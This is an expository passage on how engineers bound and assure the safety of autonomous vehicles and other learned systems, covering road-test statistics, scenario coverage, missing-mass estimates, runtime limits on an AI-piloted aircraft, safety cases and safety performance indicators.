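Waymo also collected these miles by carrying passengers on public roads. The record may justify continuing or extending the service, but it couldn't have justified the first driverless trip, so the company needed another basis for that decision. Waymo says each version of its driving system goes through a formal safety review before it reaches public roads.

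### What has to hold for the bound to hold

The zero-event formula treats the average rate of dangerous events as constant over time. The rate can vary from one mile to the next, as long as the test samples good and bad miles in their normal proportions. Suppose a company tests a thousand new cars for one year and then keeps them in service for eight. If scratched lenses and ageing radars double the rate by the fifth year, the bound will be off by a factor of two, however many miles the new cars drove. Changes in traffic can have the same effect.

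Waymo's figures are fairly reassuring here. According to Waymo's summary, a paper covering its first 56.7 million miles found reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. At 270 million miles the reductions were 93%, 86% and 82%. The later totals include the earlier miles, which would partly hide a recent deterioration, though a large one should have shown up.

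Independence is harder to achieve with a fleet. A thousand cars in one city share the same weather, maps and software, so their miles on a given day partly repeat the same test. Suppose the cars are dangerous only in an ice storm, which hits the city once every two years on average. A one-year test has a 61% chance of containing no ice storm, and adding another thousand cars doesn't change that. When a storm does come, many cars may crash on the same morning. For a hazard like this, the company has only one year of evidence, however many miles it enters into the formula.

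Repeated testing weakens the bound in a different way. A car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If its developer responds to each failure by making a change that has no effect and testing again, the chance of passing within ten tests rises to 40%. Each test is valid by itself, but someone who sees only the final pass will be misled.

The statistical argument also requires the system to stay the same. Strictly, a new software version starts again at zero miles, because even small changes can shift a system's behaviour significantly, as Betschinske and colleagues warn. No single system therefore drove all of Waymo's 270 million miles. In July 2026 the company was fitting its sixth-generation driving system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist still on board. It is reasonable to think the old miles are relevant to the new car, but there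 is no agreed way to calculate how relevant.

Finally, the test must expose the car to the same conditions as later use, in the same proportions. Suppose a company tests only in dry weather, and 1% of later driving is in snow, where the car is 100 times as dangerous. The overall risk is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 times the risk in the test.

Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles account for about 90% of Waymo's miles up to March 2026, and none of them gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Jacobs reports that in the insurance institute's study, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Some of the reduction in severe crashes may therefore come from driving on slower streets.

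Freeways are an example of where the bound stops applying. Waymo compares its crash rates with human rates on surface streets, and that comparison gives little information about driving through roadworks at 65 mph. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars handle construction zones, although federal data showed no Waymo incident related to freeway construction in Phoenix. The company evidently had reasons to pause that weren't in the crash count, and hundreds of millions of mostly urban miles couldn't have outweighed them.

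### BMW's argument for a car that drives itself in traffic jams

A carmaker can't collect hundreds of millions of miles before it sells its first car. For a Level 3 system, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request, a draft ISO document suggested about as much test driving as for today's driver assistance. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the calculation in ISO 21448 would give an infeasible test distance for higher levels of automation.

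Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW argued for the safety of its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of their examples, human drivers suffer 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. At that rate, the zero-event formula gives 20 million hours at 95% confidence, or more than 2,000 years of continuous driving for one car. They call this problem the "approval trap".

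BMW's way out is to test the parts and calculate the risk of the whole. In a simplified case, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probabilities as p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss:

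p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The estimated failure rate is 11 in a million encounters. A team that tested the whole car without using knowledge of its design would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so using that knowledge cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 stands in front of a background that makes both the radar and the lidar miss them. The failure rate then rises about tenfold, from 11 to about 111 in a million, but there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such pedestrian. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar can both struggle to tell stationary objects from the background, and they estimate sensor performance separately for such cases.

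The full argument combines several kinds of evidence. Experts list the dangerous scenarios and the factors that might affect each sensor, such as rain or the angle of another vehicle. Engineers then test on a track which factors matter. In one example, they try five combinations of conditions, 20 times each. Customers' cars supply data on how often the scenarios occur, and a development fleet supplies data on how well the new sensors work. A simulation draws conditions at random from this evidence and estimates how often people would be hurt. BMW accepts the design if the estimated rate, multiplied by a safety factor, is below the rate for human drivers at each level of injury. The count leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent.

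This is more practical than driving for 2,000 years, but it gives up the main advantage of the statistical approach, which is that a road test includes harm from causes nobody has modelled. BMW's estimate includes only the risk in the scenarios its experts listed, so it omits the risk from any they missed. Werling and colleagues write that they know of no method that can be claimed to find every dangerous scenario. They use field data during development to look for missing ones, and after release they monitor the cars and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

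The calculation also excludes software bugs. BMW controls them through the development process because engineers have no widely accepted way to validate software reliability statistically and disagree about whether one is possible. The published examples also use invented or simplified numbers, so outsiders can follow BMW's reasoning but can't check its risk estimate.

### Ways to shorten the drive

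In work funded by the supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing. Several measure a more common event in place of a rare one. In the imaginary AEB example, if another vehicle is close behind in one of every five unintended brakings, and its driver fails to stop in one of every ten such cases, then one unintended braking in 50 leads to a collision. The allowable rate of unintended braking rises from one every 3 million km to one every 60,000 km, and the test distance needed for 67% confidence falls from 3.3 million km to about 67,000 km.

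The arithmetic is sound, but the two fractions have to be right for causes nobody has identified. If the unknown trigger turns out to occur in dense traffic, a car will nearly always be close behind.

Engineers can also estimate how often collisions would happen by using extreme value analysis, which fits a curve to the closest calls in the driving data and extends it to collisions. In published studies, this gave collision rates consistent with accident statistics after much less driving than a zero-event test needs, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. A more basic worry is that the method treats a crash as a more extreme version of an ordinary close call. A car that fails to detect a fallen tree may hit it at full speed without ever having had a near miss of that kind.

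Better statistical methods offer limited help. A sequential test lets engineers check results as they come in and continue after an event, whereas the ordinary test would make them start again, but it rarely shortens the minimum drive. At 99% confidence, it can require less driving than an ordinary test with no events only if the engineers accept at least a 92% chance of failing a system that meets the stricter standard they are testing for. Bayesian methods let a team count experience with earlier models as evidence, and a sufficiently optimistic starting assumption can make the test very short. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn such experience into a starting assumption, and they recommend treating all rates as equally likely until there is one.

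Testing on difficult routes should produce dangerous events sooner, but the team would then have to give less weight to the conditions those routes over-represent. Researchers do this in simulations, but the review found no published example for road tests, perhaps because a real route has too many relevant features to weight. Replaying recorded sensor data through new software works well when only the software has changed. A new or repositioned camera may make the old recordings unrepresentative.

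Most researchers favour testing selected scenarios. A team can stage a rare situation on a track or in a simulator instead of waiting for it to occur on the road. To turn the results into a rate of harm, the team has to know how often each scenario occurs and whether the set of scenarios is complete enough. The review found no agreed threshold for completeness.

Betschinske and colleagues concluded that all ten approaches had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing. They found no major gaps in the theory behind sequential testing or the use of redundant sensors, but both lacked practical guidance. They describe their ratings as subjective. Scenario-based testing will probably take over much of the work in time, but they expect it to still depend partly on road driving, because engineers use road data to find the scenarios and to check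 how many they have covered.

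## Measuring how much of a scenario space has been tested

Scenario-based testing counts situations tested instead of miles driven. To report how much of the scenario space it has tested, a team needs a description of that space and some idea of how often the system will meet situations the description leaves out.

### From a description of the road to a test case

Most teams build the scenario space in layers. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) uses a six-layer model from the PEGASUS research project. The layers are road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. Each layer has parameters, such as lane width or road surface friction.

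*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car changes lanes in the rain while another car cuts in". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range and a probability distribution, for example a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.8. A concrete scenario picks one value for every parameter, so a simulator can run it.

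In one concrete scenario from Shinde and colleagues, an automated vehicle drives at night in the rain in the left lane of a three-lane highway, with lanes 3.6 metres wide and a friction coefficient of 0.6. An obstacle forces the vehicle towards the centre lane just as another car cuts in, 1.5 seconds from a collision. To pass the test, the vehicle has to keep a minimum gap (an illustrative 20% larger than usual because of the rain and darkness), limit its sideways acceleration, and settle in its new lane within three seconds.

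The paper combines the six layers with 21 driving behaviours, such as merging or turning left across traffic. If each layer had only five settings, testing every combination would take 21 × 5⁶ = 328,125 tests. Parameters such as speed are continuous, so the team also has to decide how finely to divide them.

### Single values, pairs and full combinations

The simplest metric is the share of individual parameter values that appear in at least one test. A stricter one is the share of pairs, such as "night" with "cyclist", that appear together in at least one test. The strictest is the share of full combinations that have been tested. The imaginary AEB campaign, with two light conditions, three kinds of weather and four obstacles, gets a different score on each metric.

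| Metric | Items to cover | Covered by the eight dry tests | Fewest tests that cover them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 9 | 7 (78%) | 4 |
| Pairs of values | 26 | 14 (54%) | 12 |
| Full combinations | 24 | 8 (33%) | 24 |

Individual parameter values are easy to cover, and a narrow set of tests can still get a high coverage score. Hodge and colleagues used language models to design 512 layouts for a simulated robot, which had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. The layouts used every tile number and every tile position, so they would score 100% on both parameters. But most had the maximum number of tiles and obstacles, and the obstacles tended to lie along eight compass directions. Randomly generated layouts covered the floor better.

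A popular compromise is to test every pair of values from different parameters instead of every full combination. With 20 parameters of four values each, there are more than a trillion full combinations but only 3,040 pairs, which a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover. This works if no failure requires a combination of more than two parameter values.

Testing every pair of objects can still miss some failures. Philip Koopman's essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign with a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a loose pole. A car may drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but it has to wait for the worker to turn the sign round. Both scenes contain the same pairs of objects, drawn from a sign, a pole and a person. Unless the test grid has a parameter for whether the pole is fixed, the two scenes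 count as the same test.

Each added variable multiplies the number of possible combinations, so the data soon covers only some of them. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people doing 14 activities, such as walking. Sorting the recordings by activity and six levels of chest-sensor tilt gave 84 possible combinations, of which 44 appeared. Adding three levels of intensity gave 252, of which 78, or 31%, appeared. Some of the missing combinations are probably impossible, such as lying down with the chest upright, but the count alone doesn't show which are impossible, which are rare, and which the researchers simply failed to record.

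Working out how much each cell matters is also difficult because conditions can be correlated. If 1% of driving is in snow and 10% of encounters involve cyclists, multiplying the two to get 0.1% overestimates how often drivers encounter cyclists in snow, because fewer people cycle when it snows. Reichenbächer and colleagues cite a similar warning in the 2022 standard. A team that argues that risk is low because a scenario is rare has to account for the link between that scenario and the conditions that trigger a fault.

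### When new recordings stop adding new types

A saturation curve plots the number of situation types found so far against the amount of driving recorded. Early on, almost every hour of driving adds a new type. Later the curve flattens, and the team may decide that it has recorded enough.

The curve's shape depends on how the rare types are distributed. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Koopman gives the point on each curve at a billion miles, and the same assumptions determine the rest.

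| Miles tested | Kinds seen, if there are 100 | Kinds seen, if there are 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | about 10 | about 10 |
| 100 million | 63 | 100 |
| 500 million | 99 | 499 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 995 |

After 10 million miles, nobody could tell the two worlds apart. After a billion miles, the curve for the first world has flattened, and the team has seen each kind of surprise about ten times. The curve for the second world is still almost straight. Even if the engineers fix everything they have found there, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

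A curve that is still rising steeply is therefore a clear sign that many types are missing. A flattening curve is weaker evidence that few are missing, because it also flattens if the fleet keeps driving the same ten routes or if the labels are too coarse to distinguish new types. If one event in 250 is of a new type, the curve looks nearly flat on a chart, but 0.4% of the events the car meets are still unfamiliar.

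### The Good–Turing estimate

That 0.4% is the missing mass, the total probability of all types not yet observed. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of events observed, and f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If a team has classified 10,000 events and 40 types have appeared once each, the estimate is 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%.

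To see why this works, suppose one of the 10,000 events is removed at random. Its type is missing from the other 9,999 only if it was one of the 40 whose type was seen only once, which has a probability of 40 in 10,000. The next event on the road is compared with 10,000 events instead of 9,999, so it has about the same chance of being new.

The team can make this estimate without knowing how many types exist. The estimate also gives an upper bound on how often unfamiliar types could cause harm. Even if every unfamiliar event ended badly, those events would make up only about 0.4% of the total.

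That is a lot by the standards of car safety. If a car meets one classifiable event per kilometre, it meets an unfamiliar one every 250 km. The hypothetical AEB system was allowed one unintended braking every 3 million km, so to stay within that limit, at most one in 12,000 unfamiliar events can cause unintended braking. The estimate does not show what the actual fraction is.

It is also only an estimate. In 2000, David McAllester and Robert Schapire proved an upper bound that holds however the probabilities are spread across types. With a confidence of at least 1 − δ:

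missing mass ≤ f₁ / n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n)

For 95% confidence and 10,000 events, the added margin is 4.56 × 0.0202, or about 9.2%. The team can therefore guarantee only that the missing mass is below 9.6%, which is 24 times the estimate. If no type had appeared exactly once, the bound would still be 9.2%. Reducing the margin to 0.4 percentage points would take about 5.3 million events.

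The estimate's error is usually much smaller than the bound, since chance typically moves a count of 40 by only about six. The bound is wide because it has to hold in the worst case. A team can get a tighter guarantee by freezing its list of types and classifying a fresh set of 10,000 events. If 40 of these events have types that aren't on the list, the missing mass is below about 0.52% with 95% confidence. If all of their types are on the list, it is below 0.03%, by the same formula engineers use for miles driven without an accident. This requires a second data set, which the team can't use to extend the list until it has finished counting.

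Both guarantees assume that the events are independent random samples of what the car will encounter in use. Such sampling is as hard to achieve for events as for miles.

### Forty rare types or four thousand

A missing mass of 0.4% could consist of 40 types with a probability of one in 10,000 each, or 4,000 types at one in a million each, and the team can't tell which from the estimate. Finding one type would remove 2.5% of the missing mass in the first case but almost none in the second. Finding a single type would solve the whole problem if it made up all the missing mass, but the team can rule that out after 10,000 events because such a type should have appeared about 40 times already.

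| | 40 unseen types, each 1 in 10,000 | 4,000 unseen types, each 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare types seen once so far | about 40 | about 40 |
| Rare types seen twice so far | about 20 | probably none |
| New types found in the next 50,000 events | nearly all 40 | about 195 |
| Missing mass after that | 0.003% | 0.38% |

In the second case, the team can report almost five times as many discoveries as in the first, but the missing mass has barely changed.

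The number of types seen exactly twice helps to tell the cases apart. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen types as f₁² / 2f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of types seen exactly once and exactly twice. In the favourable case this gives 40² / (2 × 20) = 40. In the other case f₂ will probably be zero, so the formula gives no finite answer, which is a warning that many types may remain unseen. Chao's estimate is a lower bound, so 20 types seen twice don't rule out thousands of much rarer ones.

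A distribution is heavy-tailed if its rare types are so numerous that together they carry substantial probability. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies this idea to ISO 21448. If the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour have a heavy tail, developers may not be able to afford to find enough of them to be highly confident that the car is safe, even if all the evidence about the known hazards looks good.

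Whether roads have such a tail is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide. The argument also assumes that each type needs its own fix, which is too pessimistic if several types share a cause. Koopman's team found that a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Fixing that weakness could help with raincoats, safety vests and many other types that nobody had listed. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help, but doubts that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing can be enough.

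Finding a problem doesn't guarantee a fix. Koopman cites a March 2026 article in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, which makes sophisticated behaviour easier to produce but may make bad behaviour harder to correct, though he calls this speculation.

Koopman thinks a developer has to catch enough edge cases that people can accept the risk from the rest. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Waymo's low rate of serious injuries suggests that a fleet can do well with an incomplete list of edge cases, at least in the cities where it drives. But that evidence comes from miles driven and their outcomes, and Waymo couldn't have obtained it by counting types of edge cases.

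### What counts as a type, and how bad it is

A team can change its estimated missing mass by relabelling the clips it already has. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested an NVIDIA driving model on 1,996 real clips. Seven categories, such as "lane keeping" and "intersection", covered 1,558 of them, and the other 438 went into "OTHER". If "OTHER" counts as one type, the rarest of the eight types has seven clips, so no type appears exactly once and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. If each clip in "OTHER" is its own type, the estimate is 438 / 1,996, or 22%. The right answer is presumably in between, and it depends on which differences between clips matter to the driving model.

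Pal and colleagues had the same problem with a second set of motion data, containing 1,674 recordings. When each activity counted as one type, even forward falls had 122 recordings. When they subdivided the activities by finer steps of tilt and intensity, about 95% of the recordings belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They found the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and took the match as evidence of a general property of machine-learning systems. That conclusion seems too strong, because the percentage for the motion data depends on how finely they chose to divide it.

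Their published results also don't use the Good–Turing formula, although they present their method as an extension of it. They estimate each type's probability from its share of the recordings, which gives unrecorded types a probability of zero. The 95% therefore describes types with few examples, not unrecorded ones.

Severity is a separate problem, since the formula counts a new kind of litter and a new kind of collision equally. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise to the camera images in their clips and found that tolerance of noise was a poor guide to how badly the driving model failed. It seemed to tolerate more noise at stop signals than when keeping its lane. But among the cases where the noise changed the model's written explanation of its driving, 11.8% of those at stop signals were high-severity failures, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. ("High-severity" here means a large shift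 in the planned path, and the tests didn't measure whether the car would have crashed.)

Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by its consequences. In their illustration, they call any activity with fewer than 150 recordings under-supported. Climbing stairs accounts for 8.0% of the recordings and forward falls for 7.3%, but with a weight of 0.6 for climbing stairs and 1.0 for forward falls, the falls contribute more (0.073 against 0.048). Weighting is sensible for types with too few examples, but for a type that nobody has seen, the team has no consequences to weigh and would have to assume the worst or guess.

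### Whether recent tools measure coverage

Birkemeyer and colleagues find two requirements in ISO 21448 for generated scenarios. The scenarios should cover the real world, at least for fully automated driving, and help shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. A tool can meet one requirement well without contributing much to the other, but papers often use "coverage" for both.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring coverage. It sorted 90,000 short driving scenes from the robotics company Nuro into 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. The types came from a large study of human drivers. A mostly automated annotator labelled 10,000 scenes, a vision-language model learned from these and labelled the rest, and a much smaller model then learned to predict the labels from the car's processed sensor data. The small model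 took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the larger one and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

SCOUT's average F1 score, which combines missed labels and false ones, was 0.80 out of 1. This measures labelling accuracy, and Yildiz and colleagues don't report what share of the 68 types their fleet has encountered. A developer could calculate that share from the labels, but one false label is enough to mark a type as covered when the fleet has never encountered it. The list of types is also fixed, so SCOUT can show that a known type of conflict is rare in the data but can't add new types.

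The taxonomy by Shinde and colleagues lists 21 behaviours to cover but does not measure coverage. They propose a "Behavioral Competency Coverage Score" as future work and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has published a metric of this kind. They call the list illustrative and incomplete, and note that it specifies each behaviour but not the transitions between them, such as leaving a highway and entering a town. A fleet could therefore score 100% on the 21 behaviours without anyone having examined those transitions.

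Hodge and colleagues built a system to find failures. One language model proposes a layout, a second criticises it, and a simulator runs the robot through the revised version 50 times. The first model then produces similar layouts if the robot did badly, or something different if it did well. The robot failed more often in these layouts than in random ones, where it completed about 80% of its runs. In one layout, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, it had 144 collisions in 50 runs.

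The comparison somewhat overstates the language models' advantage. Their layouts usually had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random layouts had one to ten obstacles (five to ten in a second version) and one to 20 tiles. More obstacles make the task harder wherever they are placed, so a fairer baseline would have been random layouts with the same number of obstacles. The prompt also included instructions to create complex obstacle patterns and walls, so people had already suggested some of what the system found.

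Still, moving even one scenario from unknown to known is useful, because an engineer who learns that the robot gets stuck in dense clusters can retrain it. Hodge and colleagues say that the framework has no absolute coverage metric. Applying the Good–Turing formula to its output wouldn't provide one, because the formula needs events sampled in the same proportions as the robot will meet them. For the 512 generated layouts, it would instead estimate the chance that the language model's next layout is of a new type.

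## The case for limiting and monitoring the system instead of claiming coverage

No team can show that its list of hazards is complete, and a road test long enough to bound the remaining risk is usually impractical before release. Some engineers therefore conclude that safety should depend on the list as little as possible. They still search for hazards, but they also ask how much harm the system could do if they missed one. They try to reduce that harm, stop the system when it leaves known limits, and keep checking their assumptions while it is in service.

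*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the reasoning behind this approach. Engineers face both risk, where they know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't know the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. A bridge designer who uses a safety factor of two builds for twice the expected maximum load. Standard accounts of structural engineering list "possibly unknown failure mechanisms" among the reasons for using safety factors. The extra strength can help even if nobody identifies what the calculation omitted.

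Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. To take invented numbers, if the calculated chance of sinking is one in a billion per voyage, but one such analysis in 10,000 contains a mistake that hides a real chance of one in 1,000, then the mistakes alone contribute a risk of 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million. That is a hundred times the calculated risk.

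### Removing the hazard

In 1974, hot cyclohexane leaked from a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and exploded. The plant held a large stock of cyclohexane because only a little of it reacted on each pass and the operators had to recycle the rest. According to AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, the accident inspired a 1978 lecture by the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, "What You Don't Have Can't Leak".

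In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz says that designers usually identify hazards, by HAZOP or by waiting for an accident, and then add equipment to control them. He would rather avoid the hazards by using less of a dangerous material, replacing it, using it in a less dangerous form, or eliminating the operation that needs it.

In one of his examples, a plant purifies helium by passing it over carbon cooled to −196 °C. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen, the carbon absorbs the oxygen and the mixture can explode. A HAZOP team would want to know how the oxygen might get in. If the plant instead uses silica gel, which purifies less efficiently but doesn't burn, this explosion can't happen, however the oxygen gets in.

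Kletz distinguishes inherent safety from passive protection such as fire insulation. Insulation works without anyone switching it on, but unlike a non-flammable material, it fails if it falls off or if a maintenance crew removes it and forgets to put it back.

The same reasoning applies to machines that move. A 30 kg delivery robot whose motor can't push it past 6 km/h has at most about 42 joules of kinetic energy on level ground, even if its software fails. It can't hit anyone as hard as a two-tonne car at 50 km/h, which has about 193,000 joules.

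This approach still needs a list, since someone has to know that oxygen and carbon explode or that a fast, heavy object injures people. But a list of dangerous materials and energies is much shorter than a list of the ways an accident could start. The greater difficulty is that the hazardous property is often the one people want. AIChE points out that a refinery can't make petrol non-flammable, although it can store less of it. Passengers likewise want a car to move quickly. Kletz calls his suggestions "aims, not panaceas" and notes that replacements have dangers of their own, such as the ultraviolet light used to cure solvent-free coatings.

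### Limits around an aircraft that learned to fly

If designers can't remove a hazard, they can add independent barriers. In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, using software agents to control it. The agents had learned in a simulator by deep reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas describe the safety analysis before the flights. They treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protections around it could handle that.

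The agent could send only three kinds of command: roll rate, g-load and throttle. Command limiters on the aircraft's computer clipped these to fixed minimum and maximum values. If the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits, an "envelope trip" disabled the agent. The agent's developers had also trained it to stay within limits and disable itself if it didn't, and a remote pilot could switch it off at any time. The protections on the aircraft's computer are the most valuable against an unknown flaw in the agent, because they don't depend on its training.

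The analysis found three weaknesses. The first was that the limiters didn't check combinations of commands or take earlier ones into account. If the roll limit were 60 degrees per second, to use an invented figure, an agent could command 10 degrees per second to the left, then 20 to the right, then 40 to the left. Each command would be within the limit, but the aircraft would swing more and more violently.

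The second was that testers couldn't easily change the altitude and airspeed bounds of the automatic cut-off. They therefore couldn't tighten the bounds to test it safely at a higher altitude, and would have had to fly the aircraft to its real limits. The third was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display could show "autonomy mode" when the agent wasn't in control.

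Bowers and Thomas call the protections "effective but imperfect" and say the aircraft's own mechanisms wouldn't prevent all likely concerns. Extra test procedures could cover the gaps but tended to be heavy-handed. The presentation gives no count of how often a limiter or trip intervened in flight, so it is better evidence of how the limits were designed than of how well they worked.

A limit protects only against changes in the variables it measures. For example, a trip that monitors speed and altitude won't react when another aircraft crosses the flight path at a legal speed and altitude. In the team's control diagram, people handled conflicts with weather and other aircraft by voice.

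A human backup can also lack necessary information. In an illustrative case from the same presentation, an autonomous aircraft low on fuel abandons its landing because it wrongly infers a strong crosswind from its sideways drift at altitude. The remote operator could force it to land but has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so the operator expects a normal landing and waits. The designers had left out a direct crosswind measurement because they considered it redundant.

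Defenders of limits can reply that these flaws are in a few simple mechanisms, and that the team found them without having to predict a neural network's behavior, which seems a real advantage. But the team used STPA, in sessions lasting several days, so the approach still relied on a hazard analysis, although of a smaller and more understandable part of the system.

### A safety case that includes its own doubts

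Safety cases often argue that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step of such an argument to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The step from handling the listed hazards to safety is deductive only with the added premise that the list is complete, and that premise needs its own evidence. While a team lacks that evidence, it can insert a "something missing here" claim as a reminder, which keeps the coverage claim in the argument but shows that it is unsupported.

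Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason why an argument might fail a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence for a claim is too weak or isn't relevant enough. To find the second kind, they ask how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure, for evidence e and claim c, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

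Suppose the claim is that a car stops reliably for pedestrians in snow, and the evidence is a clean set of tests on a dry road. If the car would pass these tests 95% of the time whether or not it can cope with snow, the measure is (0.95 − 0.95) / 1.90 = 0, and the tests don't support the claim. Now suppose the test is run in snow, and a car that can cope would pass 95% of the time but one that can't would pass only 10% of the time. A pass then scores (0.95 − 0.10) / 1.05 = 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question without assigning numbers.

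They require a team to answer every defeater it finds or consciously accept it as a residual doubt. A justified case is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They acknowledge that a case loses this status when there may be doubts the team doesn't know about. They also compare the search for defeaters to the search for hazards. The comparison is apt, but it raises a problem for their standard because a team can't prove that either search is complete.

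Requiring defeaters can also encourage box-ticking. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably doubts that a team includes because it can easily dismiss them, and asks for a recorded reason whenever someone dismisses a defeater. Numerical confidence estimates have limits too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's method to advanced AI, notes that they attach little significance to the absolute probabilities it gives for high-level claims. Still, a reviewer can more easily challenge a written doubt than one that is only reflected in a percentage.

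### One indicator, from assumption to response

Operating data may raise a doubt about safety that nobody had before release. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) explains that an SPI is linked to a claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

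Suppose a robotaxi's safety case assumes that the lidar misses at most one in 1,000 of the pedestrians the camera detects. The cars record every disagreement between the two sensors. In a month when the camera detects 50,000 pedestrians, the company expects at most about 50 lidar misses. It sets the threshold at 75 misses. A fleet that meets the assumption would exceed that number by chance in fewer than one month in 1,000.

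In one month, the lidar misses 130 pedestrians. The cars stop every time because the camera detects them, so accident reports would not show the misses. But the lidar's miss rate has risen to 2.6 in 1,000. If the camera misses one in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the chance that both miss a pedestrian has risen from one in a million to 2.6 in a million.

The operator first reduces the cars' speed. Its engineers then find that most misses happened beside a new kind of reflective fence around building sites, so the operator bars the cars from those streets while the engineers retrain the software. In a worse case, it could ground the fleet. It also has to correct the safety case and may add an indicator for reflective surroundings. Ratiu and colleagues include all these kinds of response in their account of how SPIs should work. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*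 (Denney and Pai, 2024), which covers aircraft that taxi autonomously, also uses the measurements to revise the risk assessment.

This indicator misses cases where the camera and the lidar both fail to detect the same pedestrian, because there is no disagreement to count. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. They propose "meta-SPIs", including an alarm for any loss that occurs without a warning from a lower-level indicator, but this alarm would reveal the missed cases only after a loss.

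The people who write the safety case also influence how demanding the indicators are. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that UL 4600 leaves them to define what "safe" means, although the standard gives them long lists of things to consider.

### Surprises that people survive

Monitoring works best when a hazard causes harmless incidents before it causes an accident. UL 4600 doesn't allow companies to rely only on counts of past losses. It also calls for leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. But Ratiu and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, because the warning may come too late, engineers may not find the cause in time, or restricting the system may not prevent the loss.

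In a large fleet, a software flaw can cause many dangerous events before engineers fix it. If a flaw causes one event every 1,000 car-days, a fleet of 1,000 cars has one a day on average. If the fix takes two weeks, another 14 events are expected unless the operator restricts the cars in the meantime. If the first event is a fatal collision, the company discovers the hazard only after someone has died.

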